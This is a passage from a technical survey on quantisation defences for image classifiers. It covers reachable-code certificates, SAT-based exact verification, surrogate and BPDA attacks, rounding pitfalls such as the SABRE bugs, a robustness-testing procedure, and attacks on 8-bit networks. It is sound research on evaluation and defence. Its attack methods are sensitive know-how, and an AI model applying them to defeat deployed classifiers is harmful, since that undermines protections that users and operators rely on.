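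An attacker can try several temperatures. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) combines 16 surrogate settings, including rectangular surrogates with widths from 0.25 to 4, with three other ways of approximating the gradient. Changing the surrogate's shape or parameters changed which test images the attack succeeded on, so an evaluation with only one setting can miss adversarial examples that another would find.

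## Defences whose codes the attacker cannot change

If the real defence correctly classifies every image within the attacker's budget, no surrogate can produce an attack that transfers to it, at any temperature. The attack may still fool the smooth version, as the second hundred-pixel attack did.

A proof that no adversarial example exists has to cover every change within the budget, so a failed attack isn't enough. Quantisers make such proofs easier, because the network behind a quantiser can receive only finitely many different inputs.

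### A certificate from reachable codes

Chen and colleagues start with a single pixel. Let x be its value, c* the nearest code and c any other code. If the attacker changes the pixel by δ, which is at most ε in either direction, the triangle inequality gives

|x + δ − c| ≥ |x − c| − ε

|x + δ − c*| ≤ |x − c*| + ε

The quantiser picks c only if the altered pixel is at least as close to c as to c*. Apart from exact ties, that requires

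|x − c| < |x − c*| + 2ε

The attacker cannot reach any code that fails this test. With 3-bit rounding and ε = 0.031, the earlier pixel at 0.40 is 0.029 from its nearest code, 3/7, so a reachable code must be within 0.029 + 0.062 = 0.091 of the pixel. The next nearest code, 2/7, is 0.114 away, so the attacker cannot change the pixel's code. For the pixel at 0.37, the limit is 0.121 and 2/7 is 0.084 away, so the attacker can reach either 2/7 or 3/7.

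The test sometimes lists a code as reachable when the attacker cannot reach it. At ε = 0.08, for example, it lists 2/7 as reachable from 0.45, although the pixel can fall only to 0.37, above the threshold at 0.357. These extra codes can make the proof fail for a safe defence but never succeed for a vulnerable one.

To certify a whole image, one runs the network on every combination of the reachable codes at each pixel. If the label is right every time, no attack within the budget can succeed. If ten pixels can each take two codes and the rest cannot change, this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs.

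### Certified digits

Chen and colleagues applied this test to the 10,000 MNIST test images, using a codebook of two grey levels. They capped the number of combinations per image at a value from 2²⁵ to 2³⁰, depending on the budget, and left any image with more combinations uncertified.

| ε | Certified | At least one combination misclassified | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
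| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The network misclassified 1.9% of the images even with no attack. At ε = 0.10, its robust accuracy on this test set is between 96.43% and 97.73%, depending on the 1.30% of images that would have taken too much computation to check. The best earlier certificate that Chen and colleagues cite for this ε was 94.18%, from a more complicated method.

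The steep fall above ε = 0.10 comes almost entirely from the cap. At every budget, Chen and colleagues certified more than 97% of the images they could check. But those images have the fewest changeable pixels, so they are probably easier to defend than the rest.

Chen and colleagues also extend the certificate from the test set to unseen digits, with 99% confidence. They multiply the certified share by 0.985, which gives 94.97% at ε = 0.10 and 4.24% at ε = 0.30. Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite, instead subtracts 1.5 percentage points, which gives 94.91% and 2.79%.

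### Between the certificate and the attack

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper bound, but the two can be compared only if they concern the same network. The certified network has the same accuracy without an attack, 98.1%, as the adversarially trained network. BPDA left that network with 97.24% accuracy at ε = 0.30, so its true robust accuracy is between 4.31% and 97.24%. For nearly all the images that account for this gap, nobody has found an adversarial example or ruled one out.

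Rounding made a larger difference to an ordinarily trained network. At ε = 0.30, its accuracy was 0% under PGD without rounding and 75.39% under BPDA with rounding to two levels. The certificates don't cover this network, so 75.39% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

### Counting what the attacker can change

MNIST suits this defence because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. In the median image, the attacker can change the code of about 47 of the 784 pixels. That gives 2⁴⁷, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, combinations, roughly four million times the cap at ε = 0.30. (Chen and colleagues print 47 as the number of combinations too, but their formula makes it the exponent.)

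In a linear network whose weights all have size m, flipping 47 pixels between 0 and 1 changes the score by at most 47m. Without rounding, moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 could change it by 235m, five times as much. Rounding may limit an attack less on a real network, because the pixels an attacker can flip are mostly greys at the edges of pen strokes, and those edges define the digit's shape.

With a codebook of 300 colours, Chen and colleagues' median CIFAR-10 image has about 300²⁷⁶ combinations, or roughly 10⁶⁸⁴. The total would be the same if each of the 1,024 pixels had between four and five reachable colours, so the exponent 276 is not the number of changeable pixels. The argument also applies to thermometer codes, because their thresholds determine which codes are reachable in the same way. In the earlier 16-level example, about 2,900 values had two reachable codes each, giving about 2²⁹⁰⁰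 combinations.

A large number of combinations doesn't prove that a defence is weak. The median digit has far too many to check, yet BPDA rarely fooled the adversarially trained network. The count measures how much freedom the attacker has and how much computation it would take to check every combination, but whether any of them fools the network depends on the network.

### Coarse codes and fine codes

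A designer could use fewer codes so that the attacker can reach fewer of them, but this discards information the network needs. Chen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with single-pixel images. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals whose classes alternate.

Suppose m = 10, pixel values are evenly spread and ε = 0.031. With the two codes 0.25 and 0.75, the attacker can change the code of only 6% of pixels. But each code covers five intervals of mixed classes, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%. With ten codes, one at the centre of each interval, accuracy is 100% before an attack, but the attacker can push 56% of pixels into a neighbouring interval, which leaves 44% robust accuracy.

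The example makes quantisation look worse than it is, because in it, pushing a pixel into the next interval changes the pixel's true class, and no classifier could be robust to that. In a photograph, the network's answer alternates under small changes while the true class stays the same. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to networks that were already vulnerable.

Their CIFAR-10 results for an ordinarily trained network, attacked with a budget of 2/255, follow the predicted pattern. The second column assumes that pixel values are evenly spread.

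| Levels | Values that can change code | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Retrained, no attack | Retrained, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 38.30% | 18.05% | 80.38% | 46.44% |
| 8 | 11% | 83.66% | 9.12% | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| 16 | 24% | 92.71% | 6.72% | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| 32 | 49% | 94.40% | 4.51% | 94.81% | 6.10% |
| 256 (no rounding) | 100% | 95.01% | 4.20% | – | – |

Retraining on rounded images recovers much of the accuracy lost to coarse codes, which reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. With two levels, the attacker could change only about 48 of the 3,072 values in an image, but still reduced the retrained network's accuracy from 80.38% to 46.44%. Limiting the attacker to a few dozen changes is therefore not enough if each change is large and the network is sensitive to it.

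Coarse rounding made an adversarially trained network less robust. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy under attack was 45.50% without rounding, 47.20% with 32 levels and 34.30% with two. The network already tolerated small changes, so coarse rounding reduced its accuracy and added little protection.

Choosing codes to fit the training images didn't help on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues built codebooks by taking the most common colour in the training images, deleting all colours close to it and repeating. With 300 colours, the ordinarily trained network kept 7.60% accuracy under attack, less than with eight evenly spaced levels per channel. CIFAR-10 colours form no separate clusters, and the algorithm picked codes along the line of greys, far from many of the colours they had to represent. On Fashion-MNIST, however, replacing this method with k-medoids clustering raised accuracy under attack from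 38.07% to 48.44%.

### When separated codes guarantee robustness

Chen and colleagues prove that quantisation works on idealised images. They make three main assumptions:

1. Each pixel comes from one of a few true codes, which are equally common and at least Γ apart.
2. Noise moves a pixel by at most Γ/8 from its true code, and larger movements are less likely.
3. There are enough training pixels for the codebook algorithm to find every true code to within ν, where Γ is more than 16ν.

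With high probability over the training data, no attacker with a budget of up to 5ν can then change any code. The network always receives the noise-free image with each true code replaced by its codebook approximation. Robust accuracy therefore equals the network's accuracy on those images, and the theorem bounds it by the worst case over all approximations within ν.

The proof adds up three distances. Noise moves the pixel by at most 2Γ/16 from its true code, the attacker moves it by less than 5Γ/16, and the codebook is off by less than Γ/16. These total less than Γ/2, so the altered pixel is within Γ/2 of the right code and more than Γ/2 from every other code.

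The same arithmetic allows any budget below 3Γ/8 − ν, which is a higher limit than 5ν. For black and white codes with Γ = 1 and a very accurate codebook, the limit is close to 0.375, which would cover the usual MNIST budget of 0.30. The theorem doesn't apply to real digits, however, because they contain grey pixels. The theorem allows no pixel values between 0.125 and 0.875, whereas the 47 changeable pixels in the median image have values roughly between 0.2 and 0.8.

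A single codebook also has to suit every image. *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (Feng, Feng and Prakash, 2020) instead builds a codebook for each image. A stop sign, for example, is mostly red and white, even if a collection of traffic photographs has no clear colour clusters.

Setting the quantiser's threshold separately for each image is provably better than using a fixed codebook on a version of MNIST that shows each digit in every pair of greys at least w levels apart. The threshold is halfway between the darkest and lightest pixels of the image the quantiser receives. The attacker can move every pixel by up to ε, and can also move the threshold by up to ε by altering the extremes. The two greys stay on their own sides of the threshold as long as 2ε < w/2, so the guarantee holds for ε < w/4. If the threshold stayed fixed at the midpoint, the limit would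 be about w/2, so the attacker's influence over the codebook halves the guarantee. A fixed codebook for the whole dataset does worse still, because some digit will have a grey right next to a threshold, and the attacker can split its background with a change of one grey level.

Feng and colleagues report attack results for photographs but no such guarantee. Under a per-pixel budget, per-image codebooks alone gave about the same accuracy as the baselines. Adding an edge-preserving blur raised accuracy on RESISC45, a set of aerial images, from 43.89% to 53.33%. These figures come from BPDA with the identity as surrogate, so they too are upper bounds.

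### Exact answers without enumeration

Chen and colleagues' certificate relied on enumeration, which limited it at larger budgets. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, replaced enumeration with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Their networks are easy to write as such conditions because the neurons output only 0 or 1.

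The inputs were rounded in steps slightly larger than 2ε, so each pixel has at most two reachable codes and one true-or-false variable describes the choice between them. When a few choices lead to a contradiction, the solver records which ones caused it and never tries them together again, which can rule out a vast number of images.

The solver finished every test image, so these figures for the larger of two convolutional networks leave no gap between the bounds:

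| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, most digits have no adversarial example, but PGD failed to find existing ones for about 10% of the test set. Chen and colleagues' attack could also have missed adversarial examples, though the networks differ too much to estimate how many.

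Exact checking came with a large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks, whose neurons output real numbers, are more accurate but much slower to check. Jia and Rinard cite an exact checker that took an average of 204 seconds per MNIST image at ε = 0.3 on a real-valued network of the same design, and ran out of time on 24.1% of images. Their own system took 0.12 seconds.

A solver can also check every possible input instead of one test image at a time. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for small networks of logic gates with thermometer-coded inputs. The solver searches for two inputs that differ by at most a set number of bits per feature but receive different labels, at least one with high confidence. If it proves that no such pair exists, the guarantee also holds for unseen data. The datasets are tables of credit,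 income and court records with 7 to 16 features, far fewer than an image has.

### Certificates for random quantisers

Randomising the quantiser makes it possible to certify a defence without analysing the network. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, add Gaussian noise to each pixel before choosing the nearest code. The attacker can then change only the probability of each code. A small change to a pixel hardly affects these probabilities unless the pixel is near a threshold between codes. With codes 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.15, moving a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 raises its chance of becoming 1 from 50% to 75%.

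Zhang and Liang measure these shifts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and sum it over all pixels. A majority vote over many noisy copies is safe if the total is less than half the square of the network's margin. The margin is the probability of the right label minus that of the most likely wrong one. It is at most 1, so the total must stay below 0.5. The pixel that moved from 0.5 to 0.6 contributes 0.14, so four such pixels would exceed the limit.

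On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the defence kept 94.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 12.0% without it. Shrinking the images first improved the certificate because there were fewer pixels to add up. On ImageNet photographs, the certificate was useful only for budgets below a tenth of one grey level out of 255. Using more codes improved accuracy on clean photographs but reduced robustness.

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, randomise the threshold instead of the pixel. In the simplest version, each pixel's threshold is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. A change of size |δ| alters a pixel's code only if the threshold falls between the pixel's old and new values, which has probability |δ|/(2λ). The probability that at least one code in the image changes is therefore at most the sum of the sizes of the pixel changes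 divided by 2λ.

This bound holds even if the thresholds move together. An 8-bit image has a limited number of distinct threshold positions, so the defence can run the network on all of them and compute the average scores exactly. If the right class leads by d in average score, no attack with a total change below λd can alter the label.

The guarantee is useful against attackers whose total change is limited, but of little use when the limit is on the change to each pixel value. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 adds up to about 95, so λ would have to exceed 95 even if the right class had the largest possible lead, 1. Fewer than one threshold in 190 would then fall between 0 and 1, and any other threshold gives black and white pixels the same code.

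## Attacks that miss examples that exist

A surrogate attack can also fail on a vulnerable defence. Feng and colleagues found a likely case when they retested the two-level codebook of Chen and colleagues on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They ran the original surrogate attack and then Square Attack, a gradient-free method that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

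| Network behind the codebook | Accuracy, surrogate attack | Accuracy, Square Attack (500 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, codebook added afterwards | 77.37% | 78.0% |
| Ordinary training on quantised images | 79.79% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial training on quantised images | 91.60% | 90.2% |

On the second network, the surrogate attack apparently missed adversarial examples for more than three-quarters of the images. All three rows use the same codebook, so the attacker can reach the same codes and only the networks' weights differ. It is odd that the first network resisted the attack so much better than the second, so the 1.6% is worth checking. Running the finished images through the hard defence again would show whether it is correct.

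### Gradients that round to zero

The loss function can make a gradient round to zero, just as a very sharp surrogate can. Attacks usually maximise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With two classes, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p. If the correct class's logit leads by Δ, then

1 − p = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

At a lead of 20, the value of 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and code that subtracts p from 1 in 32-bit arithmetic returns 0. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at a lead of about 8.

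Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, show that rounding errors can spoil the gradient before it vanishes, because they make up a growing share of it as it shrinks. The remedy is to divide all the logits by the current lead, treated as a constant, before computing the loss. The lead becomes 1 and 1 − p becomes 0.27, while the predicted label stays the same. (Yu and colleagues also calculate a scaling factor that works better than 1.)

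*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network on which 100 steps of PGD had little success because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) uses a similar rescaling when the quantisers are inside the network.

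An attack on a quantising defence can lose its gradient when the surrogate's slope and the loss gradient are both very small. If each is 10⁻²⁵, a 32-bit floating-point number can hold either one, but their product rounds to zero. The attacker can avoid this by rescaling the logits, raising the surrogate's temperature or computing in 64 bits.

### Changes lost when the image is saved

PGD works with real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole grey level from 0 to 255. Under 3-bit rounding, the threshold at 0.357 lies just above level 91. Suppose a pixel starts at level 89 and the attack pushes it to 0.358, or about level 91.3. The pixel has crossed the threshold, but saving the image rounds it to 91, which is back below the threshold, so it returns to its old code.

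Rounding is most likely to undo attacks that look for the smallest possible distortion, because they stop soon after they succeed. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) notes that rounding sometimes returns such images to the correct class. To account for this, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) counts an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding, and where necessary searches nearby images with whole-number pixel values for a better one.

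PGD with a per-pixel budget is safer from rounding. If ε = 8/255, a pixel at its limit has changed by exactly 8 grey levels. If ε = 0.031, the limit is 7.9 levels, and saving the image rounds this to 8, slightly over the budget. A strict evaluation should set ε to 8/255 or limit changes to 7 levels.

Saving can also reverse many small changes. A patch of sky might contain hundreds of pixels at level 91. Raising each by 0.4 of a level would change all their codes, but saving the image would restore the original codes by rounding the pixels back to 91. In *DMS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) round each pixel in the direction of the gradient instead. They report that this preserves attacks better than rounding to the nearest level, always rounding down or always rounding up. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) likewise chooses between neighbouring levels for each pixel so that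 the saved image remains adversarial.

When the attacker knows the quantiser, a simpler rule is to save each pixel at a neighbouring level that has the same code as the unsaved pixel. With 3-bit rounding, each code covers at least 18 levels, so at least one of the two neighbouring levels always qualifies. The network then receives exactly the same input as before saving.

### Successful images thrown away

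Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image of the search even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. This is a particular risk with a hard quantiser, because pixels can jump back and forth across its thresholds. Feng and colleagues changed PGD to return the image with the highest loss, which made it more effective against their per-image codebooks but not noticeably different against the baselines.

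AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, can also miss adversarial examples because it returns the original image when it finds none for the model it is attacking. When that model is the smooth version, the attacker loses any altered images that did not fool it but would have fooled the hard defence.

### A codebook that changes with the image

A surrogate can also leave out part of the defence. Essential Features, the per-image defence of Feng and colleagues, blurs the image and then clusters the colours of a 32 × 32 thumbnail to build a palette, dropping any colour too close to one it has already kept. When an attacker changes a pixel, the palette may change too.

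Feng and colleagues attacked this defence using BPDA. In the backward pass, they replaced the colour quantiser with the identity and differentiated through the blur as if the blur width at each pixel were fixed. The forward pass rebuilt the palette at every step, but the gradient did not include the effect of each pixel on the palette.

The earlier version with two greys, whose threshold is halfway between the darkest and lightest pixels, shows what such a gradient can miss. Suppose these two pixels are at 0.1 and 0.9, so the threshold is 0.5, and 200 background pixels are at 0.55. With ε = 0.031, the attacker can lower the background pixels only to 0.519, so they keep the light code. If the attacker also raises the darkest and lightest pixels by 0.031, the threshold rises to 0.531 and all 200 background pixels switch to the dark code.

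When the surrogate is the identity, the gradients for the darkest and lightest pixels reflect only those pixels' own colours. If the signs of these gradients are effectively random, both pixels move up only one time in four. A surrogate that included the threshold formula would pass the background's gradient to those two pixels. A soft version of the clustering could do the same for the full defence.

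These are the results for adversarially trained networks:

| Dataset | Budget | No quantiser | Per-image palette | Palette and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Per pixel | 51.72% | 50.14% | 51.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 20.15% | 29.45% | 38.46% |
| RESISC45 | Per pixel | 43.89% | 45.24% | 53.33% |
| RESISC45 | Euclidean | 12.09% | 30.80% | 52.44% |
| Imagenette | Per pixel | 75.97% | 79.90% | 80.71% |
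| Imagenette | Euclidean | 65.50% | 71.62% | 72.28% |

The Euclidean budget allows every change that the per-pixel budget allows, and many more. On RESISC45, the extra freedom lowered the undefended network's accuracy by 32 points but that of Essential Features by less than one. The attack on Essential Features may have failed to use the larger budget. Feng and colleagues instead think the blur and the palette together erase large changes to isolated pixels, but the budget also lets an attacker change a quarter of the values by twice the per-pixel limit, in broad patches that a blur would not remove.

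Feng and colleagues did check for gradient masking. On RESISC45, Square Attack left 50.6% accuracy under the per-pixel budget, within sampling error of PGD's 53.33%, and was weaker than PGD under the Euclidean budget. But it had only 1,000 queries per image, and each image has 196,608 values. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist, says black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Feng and colleagues also tried rewarding the attack for adding edges, encouraging it to use few colours and replacing the identity with Chen and colleagues' surrogate. These changes didn't improve the attack, but they all left out how a pixel affects the palette.

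### The rounding bugs in SABRE

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives two examples of badly handled rounding in SABRE, a defence that filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. SABRE's designers released four versions of the code, and Carlini broke each one by changing a single line or setting. Only the second and third versions rounded the input. In the first version, the fault was an unnecessary use of BPDA on a filter that was already differentiable.

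The second version contained a rounding function that was meant to be differentiable. The code amounts to

s(x) = r(x) − cx

where r is hard rounding and c is a small constant. Between thresholds r is flat, so the slope of s is −c. The negative slope reverses the sign of every pixel's gradient, which makes PGD lower the loss instead of raising it.

Carlini replaced this slope with that of the identity function and fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 100% of images. Carlini had trained this network using SABRE's code because the designers had not released their trained network. On MNIST, the same change succeeded on 21% of images when the defence rounded pixels to 0 or 1, and on 100% when it rounded them to the nearest 0.1. An attacker with the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 can change the rounded value of any pixel under the finer rounding, but cannot push black or white pixels across the coarse rounding's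 threshold of 0.5. The coarse rounding therefore seems to have given some real protection, whereas the finer rounding only hid the gradient.

The third version rounded each pixel to eight levels without smoothing, so PGD stalled and the defence appeared to keep 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini used the simplest surrogate, replacing the rounding with the identity on both the forward and backward passes during the attack. With the rounding restored for the final test, the attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

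Carlini (2024) points out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the original SABRE paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same plain grey image, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right. SABRE's designers replied that the argument was sound in theory but did not guarantee that any attack would find such images. However, an attacker can make a plain grey image directly, without searching for it.

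### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. For a surrogate attack, each one points to a different problem:

| Result | Likely problem with the surrogate attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an iterative one | The first gradient is useful, but later ones trap the search or lead it back |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | The surrogate's gradient is a worse guide than the loss values alone |
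| An attack with an unlimited budget falls short of 100% success | The slopes are zero or wrong; unreachable codes cannot be the reason, because every code is reachable |
| Random sampling finds examples that the gradient attack missed | Harmful codes are within reach, but the surrogate doesn't point towards them |
| A larger budget doesn't help | The search stalls before it uses the extra room |

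A quantiser can keep accuracy flat as ε grows, even without masking. With two-level rounding, for example, accuracy on purely black and white images should stay flat until ε reaches 0.5. Counting the codes an attack can reach at each ε shows whether a flat stretch is genuine.

The absence of a warning sign can also mislead. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, so a random search may find nothing even when adversarial examples exist. This may be why LS-PGA missed so many examples against thermometer codes.

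A warning sign does not prove that a defence is broken. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD with no limit on distortion against six published defences, using ten images for each. The attack failed on at least two images for every defence. A better attack might therefore lower the reported accuracies, but these failures do not show by how much.

### A test procedure

The following procedure adapts the advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* to quantisers:

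1. Test the attack on easy targets. Give it an unlimited budget, then run it at the normal budget on an ordinarily trained network with very fine codes. It should succeed on nearly every image in both tests.
2. Run both BPDA and the attack with the smooth version on both passes. Use several surrogates, including the identity and soft steps at temperatures above and below the one that suits the budget.
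3. Convert every intermediate image to 8 bits, check that it is within the budget and run it through the hard defence. Keep any image that fools it.
4. Use at least ten random starting points, and keep doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising.
5. Add an attack that needs no gradients, such as Square Attack or SPSA, and one that uses only the predicted label.
6. Attack the same network without its quantiser, continue until the network is confident in the wrong label, and test the images on the defence.
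7. Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.

Step 3 costs only one more forward pass for each image it tests.

Step 6 is a useful comparison but can be too weak to use alone. Pintor and colleagues retested a defence that used JPEG compression. The defence's designers had left the compression out when they attacked it. Accuracy was 74% under that attack, but fell to about 1% under one that used BPDA and maximised confidence in the wrong label.

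Step 7 can change the result considerably. Suppose that, out of 100 images, one attack fools images 1 to 40 and another fools images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but together they leave 30%.

Taken together, the results help to distinguish a weak attack from a robust defence:

| Test | If the attack is missing examples | If the defence is robust |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited budget | Some images survive | Every image fails |
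| More steps, restarts and temperatures | Accuracy keeps falling | Accuracy levels off |
| Gradient-free and transfer attacks | They fool images that the surrogate attack missed | They add almost nothing |
| Same attack with much finer codes | Often fails there too | Succeeds |

A defence without a certificate may still fall to a better attack, even if it gives every result in the right-hand column. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a partial check on whether an attack is strong enough for its failure to be evidence of robustness. This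 check could have exposed weak evaluations of eleven of thirteen defences that researchers later broke.

More recent guidance also stresses attack quality. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets still distort comparisons, and they rank attack implementations under identical conditions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) applies the same principle to attacks on language models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names only adversarial training and certified defences based on randomised smoothing as defences that withstand adaptive attacks.

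## Networks with quantised weights and activations

Engineers often quantise a network so that it fits on a phone or microcontroller. They store each weight in 8 bits or fewer instead of 32, and many also round the activations, the values that each layer passes to the next. An attacker's natural surrogate is the full-precision network, or the same network at another bit width.

A network with rounded weights is still a continuous function of the pixels, with an ordinary gradient, because the weights are rounded once, before any image is processed. The attacker therefore has no steps to smooth. Rounding the activations puts steps between the pixels and the output, which makes the gradient zero again.

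### How rounding errors pass through layers

Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between versions of a network at different bit widths, and offered two explanations. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, apply the same explanations to 8-bit and 16-bit networks.

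Quantisation shift is the change that rounding makes to a perturbation. As with pixels, rounding erases some small perturbations and enlarges others. Suppose a layer rounds its activations in steps of Δ and the attack changes one activation by 0.2Δ. If the activation is equally likely to start anywhere between two thresholds, the change disappears with probability 0.8 and grows to Δ with probability 0.2. The average change after rounding is still 0.2Δ, with a standard deviation of 0.4Δ.

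The next layer adds up many activations. With 100 activations, all weighted equally and pushed the same way, the sum changes by 20Δ, give or take 4Δ, so the attack keeps almost all of its effect. With only four, there is a 41% chance that the sum doesn't change at all. The next layer then rounds its own sums, and the errors build up towards the output. Rounding the weights adds a further error, but a small one at 8 bits. If the codes are evenly spaced, each weight changes by at most about 0.4% of the layer's largest weight. An example transfers if it pushes the network farther past the decision boundary than all these errors push it back.

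Gradient misalignment is a difference in direction between the two networks' gradients. Rounding alters the weights and can switch neurons on or off, which changes the paths the gradient takes back to the pixels. Rounding the activations also produces a zero gradient, so any measured angle depends on what replaces it. Costa and Pinto converted the rounded network back to floating point and used the converted network's gradient.

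### From floating point to 8 bits

Costa and Pinto rounded the weights and activations of three small image classifiers, of the kind that run on microcontrollers, to 16 or 8 bits after training. They attacked the floating-point originals, converted the adversarial images to the integer format and ran them through the rounded networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack was 88.3% in floating point, 88.2% at 16 bits and 87.5% at 8 bits. The table gives accuracy under five of the ten attacks. Its second column is the total change to an image divided by the number of values changed.

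| Attack on the floating-point network | Average change, grey levels | Floating point | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.27 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| EAD | 0.16 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 68.7% |
| Square Attack, per-pixel limit | 2.8 | 6.1% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| AutoAttack | 0.78 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, per-pixel distance | 1.1 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

AutoAttack's examples transferred almost perfectly to rounded networks, although Costa and Pinto conclude that examples transfer poorly to them. DeepFool and EAD look for the smallest change that works, and Square Attack stops at its first success, so their examples lie just past the decision boundary. At 16 bits, the network correctly classified 48% of DeepFool's previously successful examples. That is close to the half that would return to the correct side if rounding moved the boundary slightly in a random direction.

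Adversarial examples that barely cross the decision boundary transfer badly even without quantisation. *TREND* (Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues, 2020) tested full-precision CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. DeepFool's examples transferred in 5.5% of cases and PGD's in 89.9%. For a Carlini–Wagner attack, requiring high confidence in the wrong label raised the rate from 3.9% to 82.9%, but required more than five times the distortion.

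At 8 bits, some of the quantisation shift probably happens before the first layer. If the integer input has one code per grey level, a change of 0.27 levels rounds to zero, while a change of 0.78 rounds up to a full level. This would also explain why, as Costa and Pinto increased the distortion in PGD attacks, the accuracy of the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network fell in steps, while the floating-point and 16-bit networks declined smoothly together.

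The gradient measurements are harder to believe. Costa and Pinto report a cosine of 0.00 between the floating-point gradient and the gradient at either bit width on CIFAR-10, but 0.99 on coffee-leaf photographs. Demontis and colleagues' linear approximation implies that transfer gains nothing when the cosine is zero, yet PGD worked equally well on the floating-point and 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks. One possible reason is that many of the gradients had rounded to zero. When Costa and Pinto estimated gradients from small changes to the input, 70% of the entries were zero even in floating point, compared with 88% at 8 bits.

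### Direct attacks on the 8-bit network

Costa and Pinto also attacked the rounded networks directly, using only gradient-free methods. Some of these did worse than the same attack on the floating-point original. Square Attack left the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with 82.3% accuracy when run on it directly, but 29.9% when run on the original and transferred. ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes in the output probabilities, did not change the images when run on the 8-bit network.

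Both attacks rely on the network's class probabilities. An 8-bit output can represent only 256 values, so a slightly more harmful image often gets the same probabilities as the one before it. This resembles gradient masking, although neither attack computes a true gradient. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, brought the 8-bit network down to 6.5%.

The Boundary Attack needed an average Euclidean distortion of 1.38 at 8 bits, compared with 0.19 in floating point. Costa and Pinto take such differences as evidence that the decision boundary moves farther away as precision falls, but an attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. AutoAttack's transferred examples reduced accuracy on the same 8-bit network to 9.8% with a distortion of 0.17, or at most about 0.22 if rounding moves every value by a full grey level. For most images, the boundary was therefore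 much closer than the Boundary Attack's results suggested.

*Breaking TinyML* (2026) still cites the study as finding that 8-bit networks are more robust to some attacks. It criticises Costa and Pinto for applying existing attacks without considering hardware-specific weaknesses. The transferred examples suggest that the problem was simpler and the direct attacks were too weak to measure robustness.

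### Transfer across bit widths

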